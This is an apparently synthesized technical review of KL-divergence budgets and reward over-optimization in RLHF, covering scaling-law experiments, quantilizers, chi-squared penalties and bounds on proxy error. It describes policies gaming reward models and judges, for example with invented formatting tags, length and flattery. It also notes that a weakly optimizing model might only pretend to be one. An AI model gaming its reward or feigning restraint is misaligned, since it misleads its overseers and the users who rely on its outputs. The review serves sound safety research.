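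Mismatch between the generating and training software also affects the reported KL. It occurs even when the weights are identical, and *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to differences in numerical precision and the order of additions. Replies that seem to come from the current policy therefore come from a slightly different one. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found that the average difference in a batch was small, but that it reached 1.0, the largest possible value, for a few extreme tokens. Zhang's remedy is to record the probabilities that the generating program actually used, including the effect of temperature. A budget concerns the distribution that users will receive, so the measurement should use the deployment software and settings.

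### What a KL figure must state to count as a budget

The limit of sigma × sqrt(2K) on the increase in proxy error depends only on the final policy's real KL, not on how training kept it low. A developer who trained with a faulty penalty, or with none, can still measure the KL afterwards and apply the bound. For others to rely on the figure, the developer should state:

- **The two policies and their order.** The budget concerns KL(policy || reference), and the reference should be a named model that stayed fixed throughout training.
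- **The unit and the average.** The figure should be in nats per complete reply, with the typical reply length, the set of prompts, and the highest values on individual prompts as well as the mean.
- **The sampling.** The replies should be fresh ones from the final policy, generated with the temperature, token filters and software that users will encounter.
- **The estimator.** This includes any clipping or merging of tokens, the number of replies, the standard error and the largest log ratio observed.
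- **The limit.** The developer should give the value of K chosen in advance and explain what happens if the policy exceeds it. A value of beta is not a substitute.

A statement that "KL stayed below 0.02" meets almost none of these conditions. If that figure is in nats per token and replies average 1,000 tokens, the policy could be 20 nats from its reference. That is enough for a behaviour the reference shows once in 485 million replies to appear in every reply.

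## What do experiments show about KL and over-optimization?

For a given reward model and training method, KL from the reference policy predicts fairly well when true reward will start to fall, but the prediction doesn't carry over to other methods or reward models. A policy more than 100 nats from the reference can be useless or as good as any policy near the reference.

To test this, researchers need a true reward that they can compute many times during training. Human judgements are too expensive for that. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced people with a large reward model, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the true reward.

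### How gold scores rise and fall

The gold model had 6 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO. Let d be the square root of KL(policy || reference), and let the gold score be zero for the reference. The results fitted two curves:

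best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

Each combination of method and proxy has its own fitted constants a and b, and b is unrelated to the penalty weight beta. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a / (2b), where its slope, a − 2bd, is zero and the gold score is a² / (4b). The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the gold score is b × d.

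For illustration, take a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-n, and a = 0.6 and b = 0.24 for reinforcement learning:

| KL in nats | d | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.75 | 1.01 |
| 16 | 4 | 0 | 1.07 |

With these values, best-of-n peaks at 4 nats, which takes about 150 draws. Reinforcement learning peaks at 20 nats with a score of 1.08, and at 100 nats it still scores 0.47.

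Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 draws, or about 6 nats of KL, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000 draws, or about 10 nats. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL when optimized against the same proxy. Larger proxies and more training comparisons gave better gold scores and less over-optimization.

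The downturn suggests that the proxy's error and the true reward are not independent and normally distributed. If they were, true reward would keep rising with KL, as in the earlier example where 64% of every gain was real. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to replies unlike those the proxy was trained on, where its scores are less reliable.

### The same KL buys different things

Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to over-optimize. KL grows roughly with log n in best-of-n, while in PPO without a penalty it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Some of that KL comes from changes that raise neither the proxy reward nor the gold reward, such as a harmless habit of wording. Monteiro Paes and colleagues similarly found that best-of-n came close to the theoretical limit on reward at each KL, and that PPO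 fell well short of it.

Gao and colleagues conclude that KL is a poor way to compare the amount of optimization between methods. When they plotted gold score against proxy score instead of KL, best-of-n and PPO looked much more alike. A KL budget tuned on best-of-n could therefore stop a PPO run long before its gold score peaks, and one tuned on PPO could be far too loose for best-of-n.

Gao and colleagues ran most of their PPO experiments without a KL penalty, but varied its weight in one set of runs. In those runs, the gold score depended only on the KL that the policy had reached. A larger penalty made training settle at a smaller KL, much as stopping early would have done, but it did not improve the gold score at any given KL. Its benefit therefore came entirely from keeping the policy close to the reference. A larger penalty did raise the proxy score at a given KL, which widened the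 gap between proxy and gold. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to training settings.

### More comparisons move the peak

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, it recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 draws.

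With a 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, a curve in sqrt(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for log M and 80.3% for sqrt(M). This is clear evidence of very slow growth, although the two best curves fit about equally well for this proxy. If the gain is proportional to sqrt(log M), 500 times as many comparisons raise it by only 40%. Results were similar when tilted distributions replaced best-of-n, and when noise was added to the labels.

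Aouad and colleagues also prove a limit for a simplified model in which true rewards are independent and normal with standard deviation sigma:

true gain ≤ sigma × sqrt( 2 × min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) ),

where K is the KL budget and p is the share of all replies that are relevant to a given prompt. The K term comes from the usual change of measure. The other term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, and the data say nothing about the rest. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), a larger budget can't raise this limit.

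The theorem explains why gains level off but not why they reverse. Aouad and colleagues approach the limit using the average true reward given all the labels as their proxy, and optimizing that proxy further never lowers the expected true reward. The expected true reward can fall only if the proxy is worse than this one, as trained reward models usually are.

### Over-optimization without a separate reward model

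Direct preference methods such as DPO have no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven values of beta for each, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

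Win rates rose with KL and then fell. Under weak KL constraints, most runs did best within the first quarter of the training data and got worse as KL kept rising. For DPO and SLiC, the training loss had little relation to the win rate, so developers could not have used it to decide when to stop.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d (the square root of KL), the best-of-n shape, fitted about as well. The data support a win rate that rises and then falls as d increases, but they don't determine the curve's exact form.

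The same beta also led to different outcomes depending on model size and training method. The 1-billion-parameter model reached a much higher KL than the larger models and began to over-optimize almost immediately. IPO generally ended at a lower KL than the other two methods and over-optimized less.

### Is there always a single turning point?

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study methods that select among a model's outputs without changing the model. They define the hacking threshold as the setting, such as the number of draws n, beyond which true reward falls although proxy reward and KL keep rising. They state a theorem that, for best-of-n and similar methods, average true reward changes direction at most once, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

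The theorem allows any bounded, non-negative true reward, which is too broad. Suppose replies that the proxy ranks between the top 10% and the top 1% have a true reward of 1, those between the top 1% and the top 0.01% have 0, and the top 0.01% have 1 again. All other replies have 0. The average true reward under best-of-n is then:

| Draws | Average true reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 0.70 |
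| 500 | 0.06 |
| 50,000 | 0.99 |

For best-of-n, the conclusion holds if true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. Otherwise, true reward could peak again at a higher KL.

HedgeTune, Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm for finding the threshold, needs a sample of outputs with both proxy and true scores, because the threshold can't be found from KL alone. They also propose drawing a number from a Poisson distribution and adding one to get the number of candidates. If proxy rewards are uniformly distributed, the resulting policy's KL divergence is at most 0.007 nats higher than that of the tilted distribution with the same average proxy reward.

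### Length as a cheap exploit

Reward models often favour long replies, and length is easy to measure, so it is a convenient test of what a KL penalty restrains. *ODIN* (2024) compares how well models trained with different settings do against the original model at the same average reply length. A larger beta, the weight on the KL penalty, kept replies from growing too long, but it also kept the policy closer to its starting point and lowered its score. When the researchers also capped the reward for each reply, beta made little difference at lengths near the original model's.

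Changing the reward worked better. ODIN trains a reward model with two outputs, one to track length and the other to be uncorrelated with it, and discards the length output before reinforcement learning. The resulting policies scored higher at a given length than policies trained with the ordinary reward model, even when the latter were tuned more extensively.

A tight KL constraint may make a model more likely to exploit length. Rafailov and colleagues measured how well a reply's length predicted the log of its density ratio, and found that it predicted better in smaller models and under smaller KL budgets. They suggest that a model with little capacity or a small KL budget relies more on simple features. If so, a small budget limits the total change in the model, but a larger share of that change goes toward length.

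### Good policies far from the reference

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, changed the reward model and left the optimizer free. They repeatedly let a reward model choose the best of 64 replies and then lowered the scores of its choices relative to ordinary replies, while keeping its predictions of human preferences accurate. This targets the replies that the model is most likely to overrate. They then trained 1-billion-parameter Pythia policies with PPO, and a larger language model compared their summaries with human-written ones:

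| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Removing the penalty was disastrous with the ordinary reward model but helped with the pessimistic one. This policy, at 114 nats, did about as well as the one at 9.2 nats, even though the sub-Gaussian bound allows the average proxy error to rise by 15 sigma at 114 nats and only 4.3 sigma at 9.2. The bound remains valid, but it describes the worst policy at a given distance.

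The result is weaker evidence that pessimism is an improvement. The best pessimistic policy beat the best ordinary one by only 0.6 points, and at around 10 nats the pessimistic reward gave the lower win rate. The two policies without a penalty also ended at different distances.

Ackermann and colleagues compared runs more directly by plotting gold scores against KL from the original model. Runs with reference resets reached better gold scores than runs with a fixed reference did at any penalty weight. A policy's KL from the original model therefore didn't determine its true reward, even with the same reward model and basic algorithm. This differs from what Gao and colleagues saw when they varied only the penalty weight.

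*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) notes that the KL penalty limits how much a policy changes, "not the direction of that change". Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to correct the direction. For each sampled reply, they calculate the smallest change to the reward model's final layer that would make training discourage the reply instead of encouraging it, or the reverse. They give less weight to replies for which a small change is enough. In most of their tests with a gold model, this gave a higher win rate than the alternatives, including ensembles of reward models.

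A KL penalty can also be applied to only some samples. In experiments on image generators, GARDO penalized only the roughly 10% of images whose proxy scores seemed least reliable. A score was considered unreliable if the proxy ranked the image much higher within its batch than two other reward models did. One proxy measured how legibly an image displayed requested text. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised this score by producing noisy images with blurred backgrounds, while GARDO preserved image quality.

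*GARDO* reports that penalizing this small share was enough to prevent reward hacking, and that learning was faster than with a penalty on every image. But GARDO also updates the reference periodically and rewards diversity, so its overall results don't show how much the selective penalty contributed. The method would also miss a flaw that all three reward models share. In another experiment on image generators, *iADD* (2026) found that a uniform KL penalty reduced reward hacking, but that its own method did better without one.

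### Rewards from a checker or a judge

When a reward is hard to exploit, a KL penalty can simply slow learning. Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics with two kinds of reward. One was a program that compared the answer with the known solution and also checked its format. The other used a small language model as the judge of correctness. The table gives the share of correct answers on test problems:

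| Training | Program, 0.5B policy | Program, 1.5B policy | Judge, 0.5B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% |

With the program, the KL penalty lowered the smaller policy's accuracy by 8 points and barely changed the larger one's. With the judge, the penalty raised the smaller policy's accuracy slightly, by an amount comparable to the variation between runs, and raised the larger policy's from 1.9% to 55.5%. Without a penalty, policies learned to raise the judge's scores by adding extra brackets and invented formatting tags, while their accuracy fell.

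A program that grades answers can also accept wrong ones, as in the multiplication experiment by Li and colleagues. For each prompt, the exact optimum under a KL penalty then has the same ratio of wrong to right answers among those accepted as the reference policy has, whatever the penalty coefficient beta is.

### What stands in for the truth

A gold model is itself a proxy. Gao and colleagues measure the gap between a small reward model and a large one, and they say this leaves out the gap between the labels and what people actually want. The gold and proxy models may also share errors. If both reward flattery, a policy that learns to flatter will appear to improve.

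One of their examples illustrates the problem. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 draws, best-of-n chose "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With 100 to 1,000 draws, it chose an answer about tornadoes, with a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000 draws, it chose an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the correct answer, "A sponge".

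Using a language model as the judge, as Rafailov, Xu and their colleagues did, has a similar weakness, because judges have biases too, including one toward length. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) avoids both problems by using tasks with rules that a program can check exactly, including whether the policy reached its decision for the right reason. It trained policies against seven deliberately flawed checkers. In every repeated run, training against one of these checkers led to a lower true reward than training on the true reward itself, and a second checker lowered it by more. These tasks are narrow, however, and far from open-ended conversation.

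The smooth curves are also averages over many prompts. Gao and colleagues note that individual questions follow the trend less cleanly than the average, and the gold score for the riddle rose, fell and rose again. An average gold score, like an average KL, can therefore hide failures on a few prompts. If a failure affects one prompt in 1,000, a test set of 128 prompts, the number Aouad and colleagues used, has an 88% chance of containing no affected prompts.

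## How should the size and kind of budget be chosen?

Developers should base the budget on measurements of the proxy's error on the reference policy's outputs. Those worried about rare, severe failures should cap the largest density ratio as well as the KL. The KL values at which true reward peaked in past experiments are a poor guide, because the peak varied with the reward model and the training method.

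### Sampling from the top fraction

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer (2016) uses such a cap. For a fraction q that the designers choose, it works as follows:

1. Rank the reference policy's outputs by proxy reward.
2. Keep the highest-scoring outputs that together have probability q under the reference.
3. Draw one of them at random, in proportion to their reference probabilities.

If the reference imitates people, the result is a compromise between a human and a maximizer, according to *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked.

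Each output that the quantilizer keeps becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and the rest become impossible. For any cost that is never negative,

E_quantilizer[cost] = sum over outputs y of quantilizer(y) × cost(y) ≤ E_ref[cost] / q.

With q = 0.1, no kind of harm can become more than ten times as large on average as it was under the reference, even if the designers don't know what the harm is.

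The quantilizer also gets the highest average proxy reward of any policy that keeps every non-negative cost within the same factor of 1/q. One such cost is 1 for a single output and 0 for all others, so these policies can't make any output more than 1/q times as likely. Under that cap, a policy maximizes average proxy reward by giving the best-scoring outputs as much probability as the cap allows, which is what the quantilizer does.

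A quantilizer's KL from the reference is log(1/q), or 4.6 nats at q = 0.01. The table assumes normally distributed proxy rewards and gives the largest possible gain in standard deviations:

| Policy | KL in nats | Proxy gain | Highest possible rate of a one-in-a-million behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-100 | 3.6 | 2.51 | 0.01% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 4.6 | 2.67 | 0.01% |
| Any policy within 4.6 nats | 4.6 | 3.03 | 38% |

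The quantilizer caps every density ratio at 100, while the KL budget limits only an average of logarithms. A policy that shows the behaviour 38% of the time has a density ratio of about 380,000 on those replies, but the logarithm of that ratio is 12.8. Compared with the KL budget, the cap in this example lowers proxy reward by 0.37 standard deviations and makes the worst case thousands of times rarer.

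Developers can apply the cap to a language model by drawing 1,000 replies from the reference and returning one at random from the ten with the highest proxy scores. No reply is then more than 100 times as likely as it was under the reference.

The guarantee covers a single decision. If an agent quantilizes each of ten successive actions at q = 0.1, some sequences of actions can become 10^10 times as likely, and a harm that depends on the whole sequence can grow by the same factor. Quantilizing whole plans avoids this, but the agent then has to rank them. MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low utility.

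### Which errors suit a quantilizer?

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes the true reward as the proxy reward plus a hidden reward, which is the proxy error with its sign reversed. Carey assumes that the hidden reward averages at least −k under the reference. The strategy with the best guarantee then depends on how extreme the hidden reward can be:

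| Hidden reward of an output | Best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Has a known upper limit | Quantilizer |
| Has a known lower limit | Maximizing the proxy, or imitating the reference |
| Has no limit in either direction | Imitating the reference |

In the first case, if the hidden reward is never positive, the quantilizer's average true reward is at least its average proxy reward minus k/q. If the proxy can also underrate an output by up to c, the guarantee falls by a further c × (1 − q)/q, which is 99c at q = 0.01. This is because k limits only an average, so a few outputs with large hidden benefits could offset serious hidden losses elsewhere, and a quantilizer might keep the outputs with losses and drop the ones with benefits.

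Carey tested the method on a car that must climb a hill, a hopping robot and a pinball game, using recordings of human players. In all three, reinforcement learning exploited flaws in the proxy, and the quantilizers did better. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation on the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task to which the guarantee applied. A small q also leaves little data to learn from, since the top 1% of the 380 pinball recordings is about four games.

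*When to use quantilization*, a LessWrong post, explains that a quantilizer is only sometimes worth using, even when its assumptions hold. If the proxy scores all outputs about the same, imitating the reference is better, because moving away from it adds risk for almost no gain. A quantilizer helps when some fairly common outputs score much higher than the rest.

### Setting q from a generalization bound

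The quantilizer theorem takes q as given. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) leaves open the question of when an agent could adjust its own threshold instead of relying on a preset one. In *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, Jeremy Gillen proposes answering this by calculating q from a bound on how well the proxy generalizes.

The simplest version uses the proxy's mean absolute error. Suppose a bound shows that this is at most k under the reference. Absolute error is a non-negative cost, so it is at most k/q under a quantilizer, and

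E_quantilizer[true reward] ≥ E_quantilizer[proxy reward] − k/q.

The designers can choose the q that makes the right side largest. Carey's restriction on the sign of the hidden reward is unnecessary here, because absolute errors can't cancel. For a normally distributed proxy reward, measured in standard deviations from its reference average, the results are:

| Bound k on mean absolute error | Best q | KL in nats | Guaranteed true reward |
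|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18% | 1.7 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 2.6% | 3.6 | 1.94 |
| 0.001 | 0.33% | 5.7 | 2.72 |

A more accurate proxy justifies a larger budget, but a loose bound on the error weakens the guarantee. If the real error is 0.001 and the best available bound is 0.01, the guarantee drops by about 0.8 standard deviations.

Gillen's full version replaces the single proxy with a learned probability distribution over possible utility functions. The argument has four steps:

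1. A generalization bound limits the average of −log(density) under the reference, where the density is what the learned distribution assigns to the true utility of a policy.
2. This quantity can be negative, so Gillen adds a constant that makes it a valid cost.
3. A policy distribution whose largest density ratio is 1/q can then raise the average cost by at most that factor.
4. Among all utility functions that satisfy the resulting limit, one finds the worst for each policy distribution, and chooses the distribution whose worst case is best.

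Gillen tried this on an artificial problem with a beta distribution over the value of each policy. Gillen assumed a generalization bound more than ten times the actual loss, to reflect how loose such bounds are for neural networks. The best distribution was often a quantilizer. When the estimates for the highest-scoring policies were too noisy, it also excluded those policies.

In practice, the simplest bound comes from labelled examples held out of training. Suppose the error lies between 0 and 1 and averages 0.01 on 10,000 such examples from the reference. A standard 95% upper bound on the reference's average error is then 0.022, and at q = 0.05 the average error could be as high as 0.022/0.05 = 0.44.

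Gillen acknowledges that a generalization bound provides little information about situations that never occur in the training distribution, and that people can label only outcomes they can evaluate. Gillen also acknowledges that the added constant makes the bound much looser when the learned distribution is confident, and that a model trained to optimize weakly might only pretend to.

### Almost any regularizer is optimal for something

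One commenter on Gillen's post objected that almost every reasonable way of restraining a policy, including the usual KL penalty, is optimal for some worst-case problem, so developers should ask which worst case resembles the errors they face. Gillen agreed, but said the proposal's advantage is that people can measure its bound instead of guessing a number.

The objection becomes concrete when one works out the worst average error that a policy could have, given what is known about the error under the reference:

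| Known limit under the reference | Worst average error under the policy |
|---|---|
| Mean absolute error at most k | k × largest density ratio |
| Root mean square error at most s | s × sqrt(1 + chi-squared divergence) |
| log E_ref[exp(error / beta)] at most epsilon | beta × (KL + epsilon) |

Each bound on the right is tight, because some error satisfies the condition and reaches the bound. The bound in the last row follows from the Donsker-Varadhan formula, and subtracting that bound from the average proxy reward gives the RLHF objective, apart from a constant. A KL penalty is therefore the right choice for developers who can bound the average of the exponential of the error. Those who know only the error's mean square need the chi-squared divergence, and those who know only its mean absolute value need a cap on the density ratio.

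A worst-case approach isn't always right. *AISC team report*, from a project at the AI Safety Camp, points out that an agent with well-calibrated beliefs about the true reward should simply maximize its expected value. In one of the team's examples, the size of the error varies at random between actions. The highest proxy scores then come mostly from error, and the best choice is an action with a moderately high score. A quantilizer would still sample the highest-scoring actions. A reply to the LessWrong question *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* adds that someone who knew the error's distribution could calculate the best percentile and always choose it, but that small mistakes about the distribution can change the answer considerably. The AISC team regards such mistakes as the main reason to consider limiting optimization.

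### Penalizing chi-squared divergence

Fitting a reward model to the reference's replies tends to control its mean squared error on those replies, which is the case in the middle row of the table. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) build a training method on this in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. They measure coverage, or how well the labelled replies represent the new policy's replies, by the average density ratio under the new policy. This average equals 1 plus the chi-squared divergence, and it can be large even when the KL divergence is small.

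Their method, chi-squared preference optimization, aims for the policy that maximizes

E_policy[reward] − beta × ( chi-squared / 2 + KL ).

At the optimum, density ratio + log(density ratio) equals reward / beta plus a constant, so the density ratio grows roughly in proportion to the reward. Under a KL penalty alone, the ratio would grow exponentially, because its log equals reward / beta plus a constant.

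The combined penalty caps the density ratio. The ratios average 1 under the reference, so some reply must have a ratio of at most 1. If rewards span a range R, no ratio can then exceed 1 + R / beta. With a range of 1 and a beta of 0.1, the largest possible ratio is 11, while a KL penalty allows up to about 22,000. If a one-in-a-million behaviour scores 1.4 more than everything else, then with the same beta its probability at the optimum is 55% under a KL penalty and at most 0.0015% under the combined penalty.

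The method is a variant of DPO, and the main change is to replace the log density ratio in DPO's loss with the density ratio plus its logarithm. Huang and colleagues prove that, with a suitable beta, the trained policy falls short of any chosen comparison policy by an amount that grows like

sqrt( coverage × log(number of candidate policies / delta) / n ),

where n is the number of comparisons, delta is the failure probability, and coverage refers to the comparison policy. The policy therefore does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. The corresponding guarantees for DPO depend on the worst-covered candidate. In one constructed example, DPO's shortfall shrinks only like 1 / log n for any beta, while the new method's shrinks like 1 / sqrt(n).

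The theorem assumes that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the candidates include the ideal policy. Its constant grows exponentially with the range of rewards. The best beta depends on the coverage of the comparison policy, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose beta from data. If the coverage is unknown, a beta proportional to 1 / sqrt(n) gives a somewhat weaker guarantee.

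They compared the two methods on summaries of Reddit posts. The table gives win rates after different numbers of passes through the data:

| Beta | Passes | Chi-squared method | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual settings (a beta of 0.05 and one pass), the difference is within the variation between runs. A bad choice of beta or training length does far less damage with the new method. Part of this advantage comes from how the comparison was set up, because at the same beta the new method applies both the KL penalty and a chi-squared penalty.

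### Setting the penalty from a correlation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a quantity that developers could estimate, the correlation r between proxy and true reward under a starting policy. They compare policies by their occupancy measures, which record how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. Their theorem gives a lower bound on the true gain, with both gains in standard deviations under the starting policy:

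true gain ≥ (1 / r) × ( proxy gain − sqrt( (1 − r²) × chi-squared ) ).

The proof splits the standardized proxy reward into r times the standardized true reward plus sqrt(1 − r²) times a remainder uncorrelated with the true reward. By the chi-squared inequality, the average of the remainder can rise by at most sqrt(chi-squared), and rearranging gives the theorem.

The resulting objective is the proxy reward minus lambda × sqrt(chi-squared), where lambda is the proxy's standard deviation times sqrt(1 − r²). Lambda is 0.6 standard deviations when the correlation r is 0.8, and 0.87 when r is 0.5. No policy's proxy gain can exceed sqrt(chi-squared) standard deviations, so when r is 0.5, the theorem guarantees improvement only if the policy achieves more than 87% of that limit. Developers can check after training whether it did.

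Laidlaw and colleagues measure divergence over visited states because small changes in action can add up. In their simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that usually gives slightly less insulin than the starting policy looks similar at each step, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. They prove that almost every penalty based only on action probabilities fails to guarantee a gain in true reward. For a chatbot that gives a single reply, divergence over states and divergence over actions are equivalent.

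To estimate the divergence, they train a second network to tell the new policy's states and actions from the starting policy's. The table gives median true rewards, where higher is better, with traffic and glucose figures in thousands:

| Task | Starting policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
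| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The evidence for measuring visited states is stronger than the evidence for choosing chi-squared over KL. In the pandemic task, the best result, −10.24, came from a KL penalty on visited states. In a fifth test, on a language model, chi-squared scored 16.94 and KL scored 16.81, a difference smaller than the variation between the KL runs.

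Laidlaw and colleagues tried several penalty strengths for each method and reported the one with the highest true reward. Developers who can't observe the true reward couldn't make that choice. But the chi-squared and visited-state penalties worked well over a wider range of strengths, which makes a rough estimate of r more useful.

### How many bits must the designer supply?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a designer would have to specify to make unlimited optimization safe. They measure the amount specified by the mutual information between the true reward and the proxy reward. This is at most k bits if the designer conveys what they want in a k-bit message and the proxy depends on the true reward only through that message.

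They compare two baselines. The first is the value of the best policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the true reward, which is useless but harmless. The second is the value that results when a very capable agent maximizes a reward function unrelated to the true one. Marklund and colleagues expect this to be far worse, and call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the two. Their main theorem is that a proxy can keep a perfect maximizer above the threshold only if

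mutual information ≥ (1 / a) × kl( threshold || b ).

Here b is the second baseline plus half the standard deviation of the true reward at that baseline. The number a is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over possible environments. If a is small, the agent can't rely on being able to achieve any one safe outcome, so the proxy has to rank many alternatives correctly.

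If the threshold is 0.5, *b* is 0.001 and *a* is one in a million, the proxy needs about 4 million bits. A set of 100,000 comparisons supplies at most 100,000 bits. But reward models usually start from language models trained on vast amounts of human writing, which also carries information about what people want.

The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad gives no information about another. Marklund and colleagues relax this by grouping outcomes into cells with identical rewards, so that *a* becomes the chance of reaching a cell. If an agent could reach some broad cell, such as "the power stays on", half the time, the requirement in the example would fall from 4 million bits to 8 bits. They argue that grouping needn't help much, because similar outcomes may all be achievable or unachievable together. This is plausible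 for narrow cells but doubtful for broad ones. The theorem also assumes that what people value is independent of what is achievable.

Their other main result supports limited optimization. In it, the agent maximizes lambda × proxy reward minus the KL divergence from a uniform distribution over the best uninformed policies. As in PAC-Bayes, this KL compares distributions over policies, not over replies. If some of those policies are really better than others, then for any positive limit on the number of bits, some proxy within that limit and some positive lambda together beat the first baseline.

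The proof constructs a proxy equal to a small multiple of the true reward plus independent noise. A slight tilt toward this proxy helps because it is positively correlated with the true reward. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a limited amount of optimization helps with every proxy. For the flattering chatbot, where the correlation is negative, no amount of optimization helps.

The improvement can also be tiny. Suppose one of two policies has a true reward of 1 and the other 0, and nobody knows which is which. If the proxy is 0.01 times the true reward plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, choosing the policy with the higher proxy score raises the chance of picking the better one from 50% to 50.3%. Stronger optimization never hurts in this example, so the proof doesn't show which budget is best either.

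### What one must know to set a number

The choice depends first on how the error behaves under the reference, especially in its tail. If developers can justify a sub-Gaussian scale sigma and will tolerate a rise of T in the average error, the KL budget is T² / (2 × sigma²). If they can justify only a mean absolute error of 0.05 and will tolerate an average error of 1, they should cap the density ratio at 20.

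The second is the probability of the worst behaviours under the reference. If a behaviour has probability p under the reference, capping the density ratio at t / p keeps its rate at or below t. Suppose the developers will accept a rate of one in 1,000. If they check 10,000 reference replies and find no instance, p could still be as high as about 0.0003, which justifies a cap of only 3.3. To justify a cap of 100, they would have to check about 300,000 replies and find none.

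A cap also limits good behaviour that the reference rarely shows. Under a cap of 100, a solution that the reference produces once in a billion tries would appear at most once in 10 million. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects limits on the amount of optimization for a related reason. It expects them to reduce performance too much because they restrict an agent's planning and execution uniformly. Training the reference on examples of the desired behaviour can reduce this problem, since it makes good solutions more common without loosening the cap for everything else.

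The third is the cost of asking for help or refusing. Developers can enforce a cap on a trained policy by accepting each reply with probability

min( 1, cap × reference probability / policy probability )

and sending the task to a person whenever they reject one. No reply then reaches a user more often than the cap allows. But the density ratio of a whole text also reflects harmless changes in wording. A reply with a log ratio of 10 nats would pass a cap of 100 only about once in 220 tries, so a policy that typically writes such replies would refer nearly every task to a person.

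Suppose an assistant's reference deletes a user's files once in a million tasks, and raising the cap from 100 to 1,000 cuts requests for help from 20% of tasks to 10%. Over a million tasks, the higher cap saves 100,000 requests but allows up to 900 more deletions. If all 900 happen, the higher cap is worthwhile only if one deletion does less harm than about 110 requests for help.
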